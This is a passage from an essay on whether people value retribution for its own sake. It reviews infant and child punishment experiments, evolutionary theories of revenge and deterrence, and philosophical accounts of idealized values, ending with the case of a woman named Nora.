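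Finding retribution in infants would rule out one origin for it, but wouldn't show that people value it as an end for the rest of their lives. Babies like sweet milk for its own sake, yet many adults decide to resist sweets once they know more about sugar. Nor would a late start show that people value retribution only as a means. Sexual desire develops around puberty, but that doesn't mean teenagers want sex only as a means to something else.

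By the time they start school, most children have seen a lot of punishment and received some. A five-year-old who punishes another child by taking away a toy may be copying her parents. Infants have had much less chance to copy anyone, so psychologists have tried to find out whether they want wrongdoers punished.

### Puppets and falling stones

In 2011 the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet play in two acts. In the first, a puppet either helped or hindered another that was trying to open a box. In the second, the helper or hinderer dropped a ball, and one new puppet gave it back while another took it away. The infants could then reach for one of the two new puppets. Five-month-olds preferred the one that gave the ball back, whoever had dropped it. Eight-month-olds preferred that puppet when the helper had dropped the ball, but preferred the one that took it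 when the hinderer had.

The eight-month-olds liked a puppet that treated a wrongdoer badly, but an infant who dislikes the wrongdoer might like anyone who opposes it, without any idea of what it deserves. Hamlin and colleagues also asked toddlers of about 19 months to take a treat from one of two puppets, and most took it from the one that had behaved badly. Because the toddlers had to choose one, their choice shows which puppet they would rather deprive, but not whether they wanted to deprive either.

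Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, gave eight-month-olds a way to punish by looking. Two coloured shapes with eyes appeared on a screen, and if an infant looked at one for half a second, a stone fell and crushed that shape. After ten rounds, the infants watched a short film in which one shape repeatedly hit the other. They then had ten more rounds.

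After the film, the infants looked more at the aggressor. The evidence for this was weak in the first experiment, which tested 24 infants. The Bayes factor was about 2.5, meaning the results were about 2.5 times as likely if the film had changed where infants looked as if it hadn't. The researchers repeated the experiment with another 24 infants and found a Bayes factor of 24, which counts as strong evidence. The change in the second group was large enough that an infant who had looked at both shapes equally often before the film would look at the aggressor about 70 per cent of the time after it.

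Infants might look at an aggressor for reasons that have nothing to do with punishment, such as finding it interesting or frightening. Three further experiments, each with 24 infants, tested such explanations:

- Something softer fell on the shape, so looking no longer did it much harm. If the infants merely liked watching the aggressor, they should still have looked at it more.
- The stone crushed the shape that the infant was looking at only half the time. If they merely expected to see the aggressor crushed, they should still have looked at it more.
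- The shapes in the film had no eyes and did not move by themselves, so the film showed a collision rather than an attack.

The infants did not clearly look more at the aggressor in any of these, but the third result is weak because, as Kanakogi and colleagues acknowledge, the change there did not differ reliably from the change in the main experiments. Some infants may still have seen the shapes as alive, or the infants may have been reacting to the collision in the main experiments too.

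The researchers conclude that the looks were "probably decisions made with the intention to punish", though they admit they don't know whether the infants realised that their gaze was punishing anyone. They also mention that infants expect others to receive equal treatment, so an infant who has seen one shape squashed might want the other squashed too. Even if the infants did mean to punish, they could have wanted the aggressor to suffer for what it had done or to stop it from doing it again, and a falling stone would serve either purpose.

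### The preference for helpers

These experiments build on a simpler finding from 2007, when Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If infants didn't distinguish helpers from hinderers in this way, it is hard to see why they would want hinderers treated badly.

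Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. In one version with the box, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had originally chosen the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to replicate that version, neither of which found the preference. Hamlin gave Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone detailed advice for their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

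The largest test is ManyBabies 4, a joint project of 37 laboratories. Kelsey Lucca, Hamlin and colleagues published the results as *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). They used the hill scene and analysed the choices of 567 infants aged about five and a half to ten and a half months. The helper was chosen by 49 per cent. In a comparison where the characters pushed an object instead of a climber, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

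This undermines the claim that infants in their first year reliably prefer helpers after seeing the hill scene. It also casts doubt on Hamlin's 2011 result for eight-month-olds, which depends on infants judging one puppet and then judging others by how they treat it. Infants who fail the simpler task seem unlikely to manage the harder one. But the large study used a different scene from the 2011 experiment, and infants might tell two characters apart without reaching for the nicer one. In July 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported that infants looked more at a character who had helped with a ball. The researchers suggest that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill or box scenes.

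This failure casts less doubt on the experiment with the stones, because that experiment measured looking and showed one shape attacking another, which infants may recognise as bad more easily than hindering. Another laboratory still needs to replicate it. The results for toddlers and older children don't depend on what infants do, because a preference could develop in the second year. So far, the infant studies provide some evidence of hostility towards aggressors, but none that distinguishes retribution from deterrence.

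### Giving up sweets

Older children can understand instructions, so researchers can ask them to give up something of their own to punish. Katherine McAuliffe, Jillian Jordan and Felix Warneken did this in 2015 with five- and six-year-olds. The children heard how one absent child proposed to share sweets with another, and could accept or reject the division. Rejecting it sometimes meant giving up sweets of their own. Six-year-olds rejected unfair divisions more often than fair ones even when they had to give up sweets, although they rejected fewer in that case. Five-year-olds did not distinguish between fair and unfair divisions.

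Children may start giving something up to punish selfishness before or after age six. When researchers repeated this kind of experiment in several countries, children in some of them did not do so until about nine. But four-year-olds have given up stickers to take stickers from someone who contributed nothing to a shared project. *Cognitive and affective processes in children's third-party punishment* (Arini et al., 2025) cites further experiments in which children punished even though doing so had social or emotional downsides for them.

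Children's willingness to give up something of their own to punish others is no better proof that they care about desert than adults' willingness is. In 2014 Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken divided six- and eight-year-olds into teams and let them make such a sacrifice to punish selfish children. The six-year-olds punished more when the selfish child was from the other team, and more when the victim was from their own. The eight-year-olds punished more often overall and protected victims from both teams equally, but they were still harder on selfish members of the other team. A selfish act deserves the same punishment whichever team the culprit is on, so something besides desert affected whom the children punished at both ages.

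Some children who punish may mainly want to help the victim. In one experiment, five- and six-year-olds who saw a theft preferred to return the stolen item rather than punish the thief in a way that left the victim with nothing. But returning the item also took it from the thief. In another experiment, six- to nine-year-olds could give up some of their own goods either to take a selfish child's goods or to compensate the victim without affecting the selfish child. They more often chose to punish, and a wish to repair the harm can't explain why they did so when they could have helped the victim instead. Heffner and FeldmanHall's adults mostly chose to compensate the victim when they could do so fully, although they were playing a different game and didn't have to give up anything to punish.

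### Telling the wrongdoer why

Molly Crockett, who had led the experiment with hidden punishment in Zurich, joined Julia Marshall and Daniel Yudkin to test whether young children would also punish someone who couldn't learn from it. They describe the experiments in *Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives* (2021). Marshall told Dunavin (2020) that they wanted to know whether children punish simply to make wrongdoers feel bad or to teach them a lesson.

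The children, roughly four to seven years old, first played an enjoyable game on an iPad. They then learned that another child had torn up someone's drawing. They could stop that child from playing with the iPad, but only by giving up their own chance to play. Some children heard that the wrongdoer would find out why the iPad was unavailable, while others heard that the wrongdoer would never be told.

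In the second group, 26 per cent still punished, according to Medical Xpress (2020). Considerably more did so when the wrongdoer would learn the reason. The researchers conclude that young children have both motives. Marshall said they seem "equipped at an early age" with a desire for just deserts and to improve the wrongdoer's behaviour.

The 26 per cent are the better evidence for retribution, since they gave up something they enjoyed for a punishment that came with no explanation. But most children are used to wrongdoers being told why they have lost a toy, or being able to guess. A five-year-old may have assumed that this wrongdoer would guess too, despite what the researchers said. Other children may have punished because they thought that is what happens to people who tear up drawings, without wanting the punishment to achieve anything further. Researchers could check the first possibility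 by asking the children afterwards whether the wrongdoer would do it again. Children who expected the wrongdoer to improve even without an explanation would not have been punishing only because the wrongdoer deserved it.

The children punished more when the wrongdoer would be told why, but this result is as ambiguous as it is in adults. They may have wanted better behaviour, valued the wrongdoer's understanding for its own sake, or expected the explanation to make him feel worse. Even those who wanted better behaviour may have hoped he would see why tearing up drawings is wrong, which is reform rather than deterrence.

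### Ten-year-olds in an imaginary chatroom

Mathias Twardawski and Benjamin Hilbig separated the motives more finely in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*. They asked 238 German schoolchildren, aged nine to twelve, to imagine a chatroom where one child had ten piggy banks and decided how many to give to a second. Each bank held an unknown number of coins. Once the banks were open, the first child always had 24 coins, the second had 6 and the participant had 10. The participant could then spend coins, each of which took two from the first child.

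Because the banks held random amounts, a child who ended up with few coins couldn't tell punishment from bad luck unless somebody reported it. The researchers varied who would receive such a report. They also included a round in which the child had given away half of the banks and was ahead only by chance. The averages were:

| How the child shared | Who would learn of the deduction | Coins spent |
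|---|---|---|
| Fairly, but ended up ahead by luck | Nobody | 4.55 |
| Unfairly | Nobody | 5.10 |
| Unfairly | The unfair child | 6.18 |
| Unfairly | Another child, but not the unfair one | 6.38 |

The participants spent almost as much on taking coins from a fair child who had been lucky as on secretly taking them from an unfair one. The difference was about half a coin. They spent 1.1 coins more when the unfair child was told about the punishment than when they punished in secret, and 1.3 more when the other child was told instead. The researchers interpret these three differences as measures of retribution, deterrence of the offender and deterrence of others, and conclude that all three motives played a part. If they are right, each deterrent motive was about twice as strong as retribution, and a dislike of unequal outcomes was stronger than any of the three.

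If children punished more when the offender knew about it only because being told would hurt, they would have no reason to punish more when someone else learned of it, yet the last row shows that they did. However, being observed makes adults punish more, even when the observer isn't tempted to offend. Ten-year-olds may likewise have wanted the other child to think well of them, although the game was supposed to be anonymous.

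The design also makes the comparison between motives less certain. Every child played the rounds in the order shown in the table, and average spending rose each round. Children could have become more willing to spend as they went along, or guessed that a change in the rules called for a change in their answer, especially after the researchers had explained the change to the whole class. The children also knew that the coins and the other players were imaginary, so they gave up nothing real by punishing. The researchers did not test whether the children understood the rules, because they did not want the task to feel like an exam, but the children rated it as easy.

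### When children judge teachers

Strauß and Bondü (2022) asked German children of about nine how appropriate they considered a teacher's possible responses to a pupil who broke a rule. According to *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?*, they interviewed the children by telephone because of the pandemic. They designed each response to serve only one motive. Overall, the children rated retributive and forward-looking responses as equally appropriate.

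The editors suggest that desert may not dominate children's punishment as it does adults'. The difference between the nine-year-olds and the adults may instead come from the questions they were asked. Most of the adult studies the editors have in mind asked a different kind of question, and when Twardawski and colleagues let adults rate specific reactions to a burglary, prevention was popular with them too. Children may also expect different things from a teacher, whose job is partly to improve pupils, than they would want after a playground quarrel of their own.

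### Justice without strategy

*Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice*, an article published in June 2026 in the journal *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, reviews the evidence on costly punishment. It argues that young children punish out of moral concern rather than strategy, because they make sacrifices to punish people who break norms even when they have nothing to gain. On this view, concern for reputation and self-protection appears only later and builds on the earlier concern for justice.

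If that order is right, people don't start punishing to impress others and then continue out of habit. But sincere outrage could still have evolved because it led others to trust the people who felt it. Children who inherited this disposition would feel outrage long before they understood how it could benefit them.

The article mainly contrasts self-interest with morality, which differs from the contrast between deterrence and desert. A six-year-old who gives up a sweet so that a selfish child will share with others next time is neither selfish nor retributive. The article attributes children's punishment to a mixture of egalitarian norms, retribution and a wish to relieve victims' distress. Of these, only retribution is a concern with desert, and the ten-year-olds who took coins from a lucky but fair child suggest that egalitarian norms may play a large part.

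### Which comes first

By about six, children appear to punish both to give wrongdoers what they deserve and to prevent further wrongdoing, and no study has shown convincingly that either motive comes first. The best evidence for early retribution is that a quarter of Marshall's children punished a wrongdoer who wouldn't be told why. There is also a little evidence from younger children. *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, in which preschoolers acted out punishments with dolls, concludes that they were probably motivated at least partly by what the wrongdoer deserved. But an adult had first demonstrated punishment to them, and it is unclear how many would have thought of it themselves.

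Children seem to want to change a wrongdoer's behaviour at least as much as they want the wrongdoer to get what he deserves, and the first motive may be easier to detect. *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* cites an experiment in which five- to eight-year-olds expected punishment to stop an offender from reoffending. They were less clear that it would discourage onlookers, an idea that children may not grasp until about eight. In another experiment it cites, children were asked how to hand out unpopular tasks. They chose to divide them equally until about eight to ten, when they began to assign them by what people deserved. Deciding who deserves which chores takes more careful comparison than wanting a child who tore up a drawing to lose the iPad, so this result may not mean that the wish to prevent wrongdoing develops first.

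Because both motives appear early, the learned-rule account could still be true. By five, children already expect punishment to change an offender, so they could have wanted it for that reason at first and later begun to apply it where it does no good. Researchers would have better evidence against this account if they found children who wanted wrongdoers to suffer but didn't yet expect punishment to change their behavior. Such children would probably be under five, and it is difficult to explain to children that young that the offender will never know.

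## Whether the motive would survive fuller knowledge and reflection

A child who punishes to stop others from snatching toys may give it up as an adult if she learns that it stops nobody. A child who simply wants the snatcher to suffer would have no reason to change her mind. Adults could resemble either child, and three hypotheses about them remain:

- Retribution is a terminal value. People want wrongdoers to get what they deserve, whatever follows from it.
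- Retribution is a rule of thumb for deterrence. People want less wrongdoing, and they give wrongdoers what they deserve because they assume that this usually achieves it, much as the moral-heuristics account claims.
- Retribution evolved because it deterred, but people experience it as an end. Those who retaliated suffered fewer wrongs and left more descendants, who inherited a wish to make wrongdoers suffer rather than a wish to deter them.

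The evolutionary hypothesis is easy to confuse with the rule of thumb because both involve deterrence. If retribution is a rule of thumb, people want deterrence. On the evolutionary hypothesis, retribution is now a terminal value, and nobody need ever have wanted deterrence. This hypothesis needs separate treatment from the simpler claim that retribution is a terminal value because it also explains how retribution became one, and people who learned that explanation might think differently about what they want.

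### Why anger might deter better than calculation

If deterrence was what helped our ancestors, a desire for retribution may have served them better than a simple desire to deter. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people who only calculate are easy to exploit. In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith takes it, Jones can get it back and have him jailed, but only by spending a day in court and losing $300 in earnings, which would leave him $100 worse off than letting the matter drop. Smith can therefore steal the briefcase safely if he knows that Jones cares only about money. But if he knows that a theft would make Jones angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps the briefcase without losing a day's pay.

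Jones's threat therefore works best if he would carry it out even when doing so no longer benefits him. Frank calls something that binds people in this way a commitment device, and he thinks anger is one.

A calculating Jones could also go to court, because doing so would warn the next thief. *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) gives Frank's answer, which is that people give too much weight to immediate costs and anger makes up for this. Collins is less convinced by Frank's claim that emotions are hard to fake. If Jones can merely act furious, he gets the protection without going to court. Smith might find him out by calling his bluff, but then Jones's record of punishing people protects him, rather than his visible temper. The model in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that such a record can be enough for retaliation to evolve, provided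 that others can learn, at some cost, about recent punishments.

McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that humans evolved a system for revenge because revenge deterred others from harming the avenger. Their theory depends on how much one person values another's welfare compared with his own. Someone who values your welfare half as much as his own will make you lose up to 2 units of welfare to gain 1 for himself. If he harms you deliberately, you learn that he values your welfare less than you thought, and revenge gives him a reason to treat you as though he valued it more. You don't learn this from an accident. The theory therefore predicts that people will punish deliberate harm more than accidental harm, as they do, without assuming that they are thinking about desert.

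McCullough and colleagues seek to explain why people retaliate for themselves and for those whose welfare affects their own, and they explicitly leave out judges and other officials. Cushman (2015) fills part of this gap in *Punishment in Humans*. He argues that punishment evolved to teach social partners how to behave in future, and that courts, churches and schools now use the resulting intuitions about who deserves what. A juror may therefore judge a stranger using intuitions that evolved for dealing with social partners.

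Even if the purpose of punishing is to teach, selection can favour victims who keep punishing an offender who isn't learning. *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) models when learning from experience helps a thief and when it helps a victim. A thief does well to learn, because he can stop stealing from people who punish him. A victim who learns may do badly, because punishing leaves her worse off at once, while any fall in theft comes later. She may give up just before punishing would have worked.

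Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, uses a heat-seeking missile to show how such a disposition could work. Engineers can build a missile that turns towards whatever is getting hotter but has no representation of the aircraft it will hit. Anger might similarly respond to what somebody has done, without any representation of the deterrence that made anger useful.

None of this directly explains why people punish in secret, which cannot make anyone more afraid of them. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* compares secret punishment to men's attraction to women who use contraception, which persists even though attraction evolved because it led to children. Likewise, a disposition to punish could have evolved where wrongdoers usually learned they had been punished, and still operate in an experiment where they don't. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute,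 because the theory then fits both punishment that deters and punishment that can't.

### Making the offender pay

Deterrence may not be the only effect that made punishment worthwhile. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh (2023) propose that customary punishments help victims and offenders to cooperate again. In their example, Léo steals a pig from Manvir. If Léo only returns a pig, Manvir still has reason to fear another theft, so he demands something extra. If he demands too much, Léo may fight back or cut ties with him. They should therefore settle on a payment that matches the wrong, which someone who thinks offenders should get what they deserve would also recommend, for other reasons.

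Fitouchi and Singh tested this on reports of 97 wrongs among the Kiowa of North America, the 302 well-documented Mentawai cases, and accounts of justice among the Nuer of South Sudan. Outsiders rarely punished anyone (they did for 6.6 per cent of the Kiowa offences) and mostly tried to settle the quarrel. When offenders paid nothing, the two sides tended to cooperate less afterwards. Among the Mentawai, according to *How justice works in a small-scale society*, people often attributed unusually low or high payments to friendship or dealings between the two sides, and a quarter mentioned kinship. Desert doesn't easily explain why cousins would pay less, since stealing from a cousin seems at least as bad as stealing from a stranger.

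Customs can restore cooperation without anyone having that in mind, so these records are weak evidence of what individuals want. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society*, which *Psychological Science* published online in May 2026, reports four experiments in which 74 Mentawai and 600 American adults judged what should happen to offenders. Participants wanted victims to receive the same kind of thing they had lost. They also wanted offenders to face an additional penalty, which was higher if the offence was deliberate or the offender had done it before. They wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more from the offence.

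The study interprets these answers as evidence that people want both compensation and deterrence. The demand for repayment in kind is the best evidence for compensation, because a thief loses as much by paying the price of a pig as by handing one over. The other results fit either deterrence or desert. For instance, people may want repeat offenders to pay more because they need more discouragement, or because they think it is worse to commit an offense again after being punished for it.

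If the study is right, the evolutionary hypothesis should be broader than Frank's. People may have inherited a wish to see the victim compensated and the offender worse off, without sharply distinguishing the two. Many might then be content with less suffering than a strict retributivist would demand, as long as the offender compensated the victim and lost something more.

### What a better-informed person would want

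Philosophers have long doubted that what people want is a reliable guide to what they value, since people want many things only because they are ignorant or confused. One remedy, called idealization, is to work out what a person would value if she were better informed, more consistent and more reflective. The main versions differ in how the person is changed and what question is then asked.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant facts, without anyone telling her what she ought to want. Brandt thought this would weaken desires that rest on false beliefs or are exaggerated by childhood hardship. A miser who grew up poor might keep hoarding after learning that he is rich, but stop once he had thought about his wealth often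 and vividly enough.

In 1986, Peter Railton instead asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids. That judgement takes account of the actual Lonnie's condition, which the fully informed Lonnie need not share.

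In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug therefore desires it without valuing it. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied idealization to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, so far as their idealized wishes agreed.

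### The stripping argument

If people punish mainly to deter, idealization might remove their wish for retribution. The argument strips a person's desires down to the things she wants for their own sake:

1. People want retribution as a means to deterrence.
2. Retribution often fails to deter, or deters less well than something else would.
3. A better-informed and more reflective person gives up means that fail.

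So such a person would give up retribution. Wilson (2020) similarly argues in *Retribution as Ancient Artifact and Modern Malady* that retribution no longer serves any purpose and should not count as a legitimate aim of punishment. She compares moral outrage to the fight-or-flight response, which helped our ancestors escape from lions but now makes it harder to speak in public. Her conclusion is about policy, and people could accept it and still want offenders to suffer.

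How well the argument works depends on which hypothesis is true:

| Premise | Terminal value | Rule of thumb | Evolved, but felt as an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want retribution as a means to deterrence | False | True | False, though it deterred our ancestors' enemies |
| Retribution often fails to deter | Perhaps true, but no reason to stop wanting it | Perhaps true, and a reason to drop the rule | Perhaps true, but no reason to stop wanting it |
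| A better-informed person drops failed means | True, but retribution is not one | Usually true | True, but retribution is not one |

If the evolutionary hypothesis is correct, the argument seems sound only because "a means to deterrence" is ambiguous. Retribution may have been a means of spreading genes, but a person isn't obliged to want what helped her genes. Parents don't love their children in order to have more descendants, and they wouldn't stop loving them if they learned the children were infertile.

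Even if people use retribution as a rule of thumb, the evidence doesn't fully support the premise that it fails. Wilson cites studies in which prison did not reduce reoffending compared with other sentences, and may have increased it. But those studies cover only the offenders who were sentenced, and prison could still discourage other people. A sentence that fits the crime presumably deters some of them, and it fails as a deterrent mainly where desert and deterrence call for different sentences, as with crimes that are hard to detect. In such cases, a person who gave up retribution could become harsher. Someone who understood this and wanted to deter crime would raise the sentence of Boris, the embezzler whose employer kept poor records, from the six months he would receive on the desert view to thirty.

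She might also decide to keep her anger. Jones's temper protects his briefcase only as long as he would really go to court, so if he wanted only fewer thefts, he could have good reason to keep his temper. That reason is weaker where the police will act for him. *To Blame or to Forgive?* suggests that forgiveness can also reduce the risk of further wrongs, by making the relationship more valuable to the offender, and *Are We Obligated to Our Instincts?* argues that a better social environment could leave little need for deterrence. Someone who wanted only deterrence should welcome these alternatives, whereas a retributivist would object that the wrongdoer had gone unpunished.

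Most American supporters of the death penalty say they would keep it even if it didn't deter, which we wouldn't expect if retribution were only a rule of thumb for preventing harm. But accepting a premise during an interview involves much less thought than the repeated and vivid reflection Brandt describes. People may also have started with a rule for preventing harm and come to want retribution for itself, as Allport's miser did with money. Learning that it doesn't deter would then not be enough to change their minds, but Brandt's procedure might be. A woman who learned to want every thief punished because she grew up where nobody kept order could find that the desire weakened once she had often thought about how different her life is now.

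### Learning where the desire came from

Full information would include the origin of the desire to punish. The philosopher Joshua Greene argues that we have a taste for retribution because it helped our ancestors spread their genes, and that we would have it whether or not wrongdoers deserved to suffer. Wiegman defends a narrower version of this argument. He says that if anger gave us retributive intuitions because of their biological consequences, those intuitions are poor evidence that punishment has value apart from its consequences. He thinks this version avoids the usual objection to Greene, that evolution also explains why we think pain is bad, and hardly anyone wants to give up that belief.

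These arguments challenge the belief that it is morally good in itself for wrongdoers to receive the punishment they deserve, which is part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of retributive justice. Someone who wants murderers to suffer because she holds this belief might want it less if she came to doubt it. If she wants them to suffer but doesn't hold the belief, the arguments give her nothing to doubt. Learning where a desire came from need not weaken it either, since parents who learn why parental love evolved mostly go on loving their children. But parents are also glad to love their children, and the desire for revenge may be less likely to last because not everyone who has it is glad to have it.

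Retribution could be more vulnerable to a discovery about free will than to one about deterrence. IAI's *Morality is motivated by getting revenge* argues that wanting wrongdoers to suffer requires us to believe they are responsible in a way that justifies blaming them purely for what they did. It adds that the desire to strike back makes this belief seem too obvious to question. If nobody is responsible in this sense, nobody is guilty in the way that retribution requires. A sincere retributivist who learned this would be in the same position as police who discover they are holding an innocent man, except that there would be no guilty person to look for.

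In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues found that people recommended shorter prison sentences after reading arguments against free will. But a later meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues found little evidence that weakening people's belief in free will changes how they behave. Reading one passage also falls far short of full information. Philosophers still disagree about whether people have the kind of responsibility that desert requires, so nobody can yet say what a fully informed person would believe.

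### Atrocities and second thoughts

Michael Moore, the legal philosopher whose view Bauer and Poama tested, gave the best-known argument that retribution would survive reflection. In *The Moral Worth of Retribution* (1987), he asks readers to imagine a terrible crime where punishing the criminal would do no good, and to decide whether he should be punished anyway. Moore expects most people to say yes, and to still say yes after thinking it over. He concludes that the best explanation of these judgments is the principle that wrongdoers deserve punishment.

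A scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* illustrates such a case. Ivan tells his brother Alyosha, a gentle novice monk, about a landowner who set his hounds on an eight-year-old serf for hurting a dog's paw. The hounds tore the boy apart in front of his mother. Ivan asks what should be done with the landowner, and Alyosha murmurs that he should be shot, although nobody has mentioned deterring other landowners.

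Moore takes seriously Nietzsche's suspicion that retributive judgments come from envy and cruelty. He answers it by imagining that he had committed the crime himself. If he had killed a sleeping woman with a claw hammer, as one man did, he hopes he would feel "guilty unto death". He would think he deserved to suffer, and this guilt would not come from envy or a love of cruelty. Moore adds that it would be condescending to hold himself responsible in this way and excuse everyone else.

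This is a good reply to the charge of cruelty, but guilt doesn't clearly support retribution. People who feel guilty often want to make amends, and in Bauer and Poama's experiment justice seemed more complete when an offender tried to make amends than when he was unhappy. Evolution could also explain guilt, which Frank treats as a commitment device, like anger. And readers horrified by the crime may not manage to suppose that punishing the criminal would do no good.

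In *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism*, Levy argues that people condemn vengeance in general but side with it when they learn what the offender did. He gives the example of Michelle Knight, whom Ariel Castro held prisoner in his Ohio house for eleven years and raped and tortured. At Castro's sentencing in 2013, Knight told him, "Now your hell is just beginning." Levy thinks almost everyone would say she was justified, although a politician who said the same thing to a rival would ruin their career.

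Levy offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, it matters which judgment people would keep after reflection. Wilson would trust the general one, on the grounds that outrage at a particular crime distorts our thinking, while Moore would trust the particular one. Idealization doesn't settle this neutrally. Lewis requires people to imagine things as fully as possible, and someone who fully imagines those eleven years will probably be furious. Her anger could be a distortion that reflection should correct, or part of understanding what happened.

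Many people disown the retributive motive, which is the main evidence that it would not survive. The men in Crockett's hidden-punishment experiment rated retribution low as a reason for punishing, and few of Bauer and Poama's participants spontaneously named suffering as the most important aim of punishment. But people can disown a motive because they don't have it, because they won't admit to it, or because they wish they didn't have it. Lewis would say only of the last group that they want retribution without valuing it. Researchers could look for this group by asking people who want an offender to suffer whether they would take a pill that removed that desire and changed nothing else.

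The motive people disown may also be narrower than retribution. Levy says that most people repudiate revenge, which can include a personal grudge and pleasure in the offender's pain. Kant rejected hatred as a motive but still wanted the last murderer executed. A person who reflected might therefore stop wanting to enjoy a murderer's suffering but still think the murderer should be in prison.

### One woman, two idealizations

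Suppose that thirty years ago Victor killed Nora's brother in a robbery. Victor fled abroad and has lived there quietly under another name ever since. Nora has found him, and she would pay 5,000 to have him arrested and jailed. She would pay 2,000 because she believes that he will rob again and that his arrest will deter other robbers. She would pay the other 3,000 to give him what he deserves.

Brandt's procedure begins by correcting her beliefs. She learns that Victor is too frail to rob anyone, and that his case is too old and obscure to frighten other robbers. The first 2,000 disappears, as the stripping argument predicts. She then repeatedly pictures her brother's last minutes, Victor's remorse, and what prison would be like for a sick old man. If picturing these things doesn't change how she feels, she would still pay 3,000, and Brandt would call the remaining desire rational because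 it persisted after she had learned the facts and repeatedly pictured them.

Railton and Lewis would ask Nora what she wants to want. She learns the same facts and is again no longer willing to pay the first 2,000. She then considers her remaining desire to see Victor in jail. It has kept her from sleeping well for years, she admires people who have forgiven worse, and she would stop wanting this if she could. Her fully informed self advises her to let the desire go, and once she has, she would pay nothing.

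Nora's character and the facts are the same in both procedures, and both remove the part of her desire that depended on deterrence. They give different results for the rest of her desire because Brandt asks whether it persists, while Railton and Lewis ask whether she would want it to persist.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati have given reasons to doubt that more information would bring the answers together. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can take in every kind of experience from a single point of view. For example, part of what it is like to grow up Amish is not knowing other ways of life at first hand, so someone who has already lived those other ways can't find out what it is like. Similarly, Nora can't learn both what it is like to have forgiven Victor at once and what it is like to have hated him for thirty years without one experience affecting the other. The order may matter too, since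 she may end up angrier if she hears Victor's remorse before she relives her brother's death than if she hears it afterwards.

Rosati added in 1995 that people respond to information according to their character, so an idealization has to specify what the informed person is like. If it keeps Nora's temperament as it is, it may preserve faults she would like to correct. If it makes her calmer and more generous, she can reasonably ask why she should take advice from somebody so unlike her.

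The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith who ran the sentencing experiments) develops this worry in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He argues that there are many reasonable ways to idealize a person, that they can lead to different values, and that her present attitudes may not determine which one is correct. She can use her values to choose between procedures, but those are the values she hoped a procedure would check. Nora will prefer Brandt's procedure if she trusts her anger and Lewis's if she is ashamed of it. If she feels both, she may have to decide what kind of person to be, because there may be no fact about what she really wanted all along.
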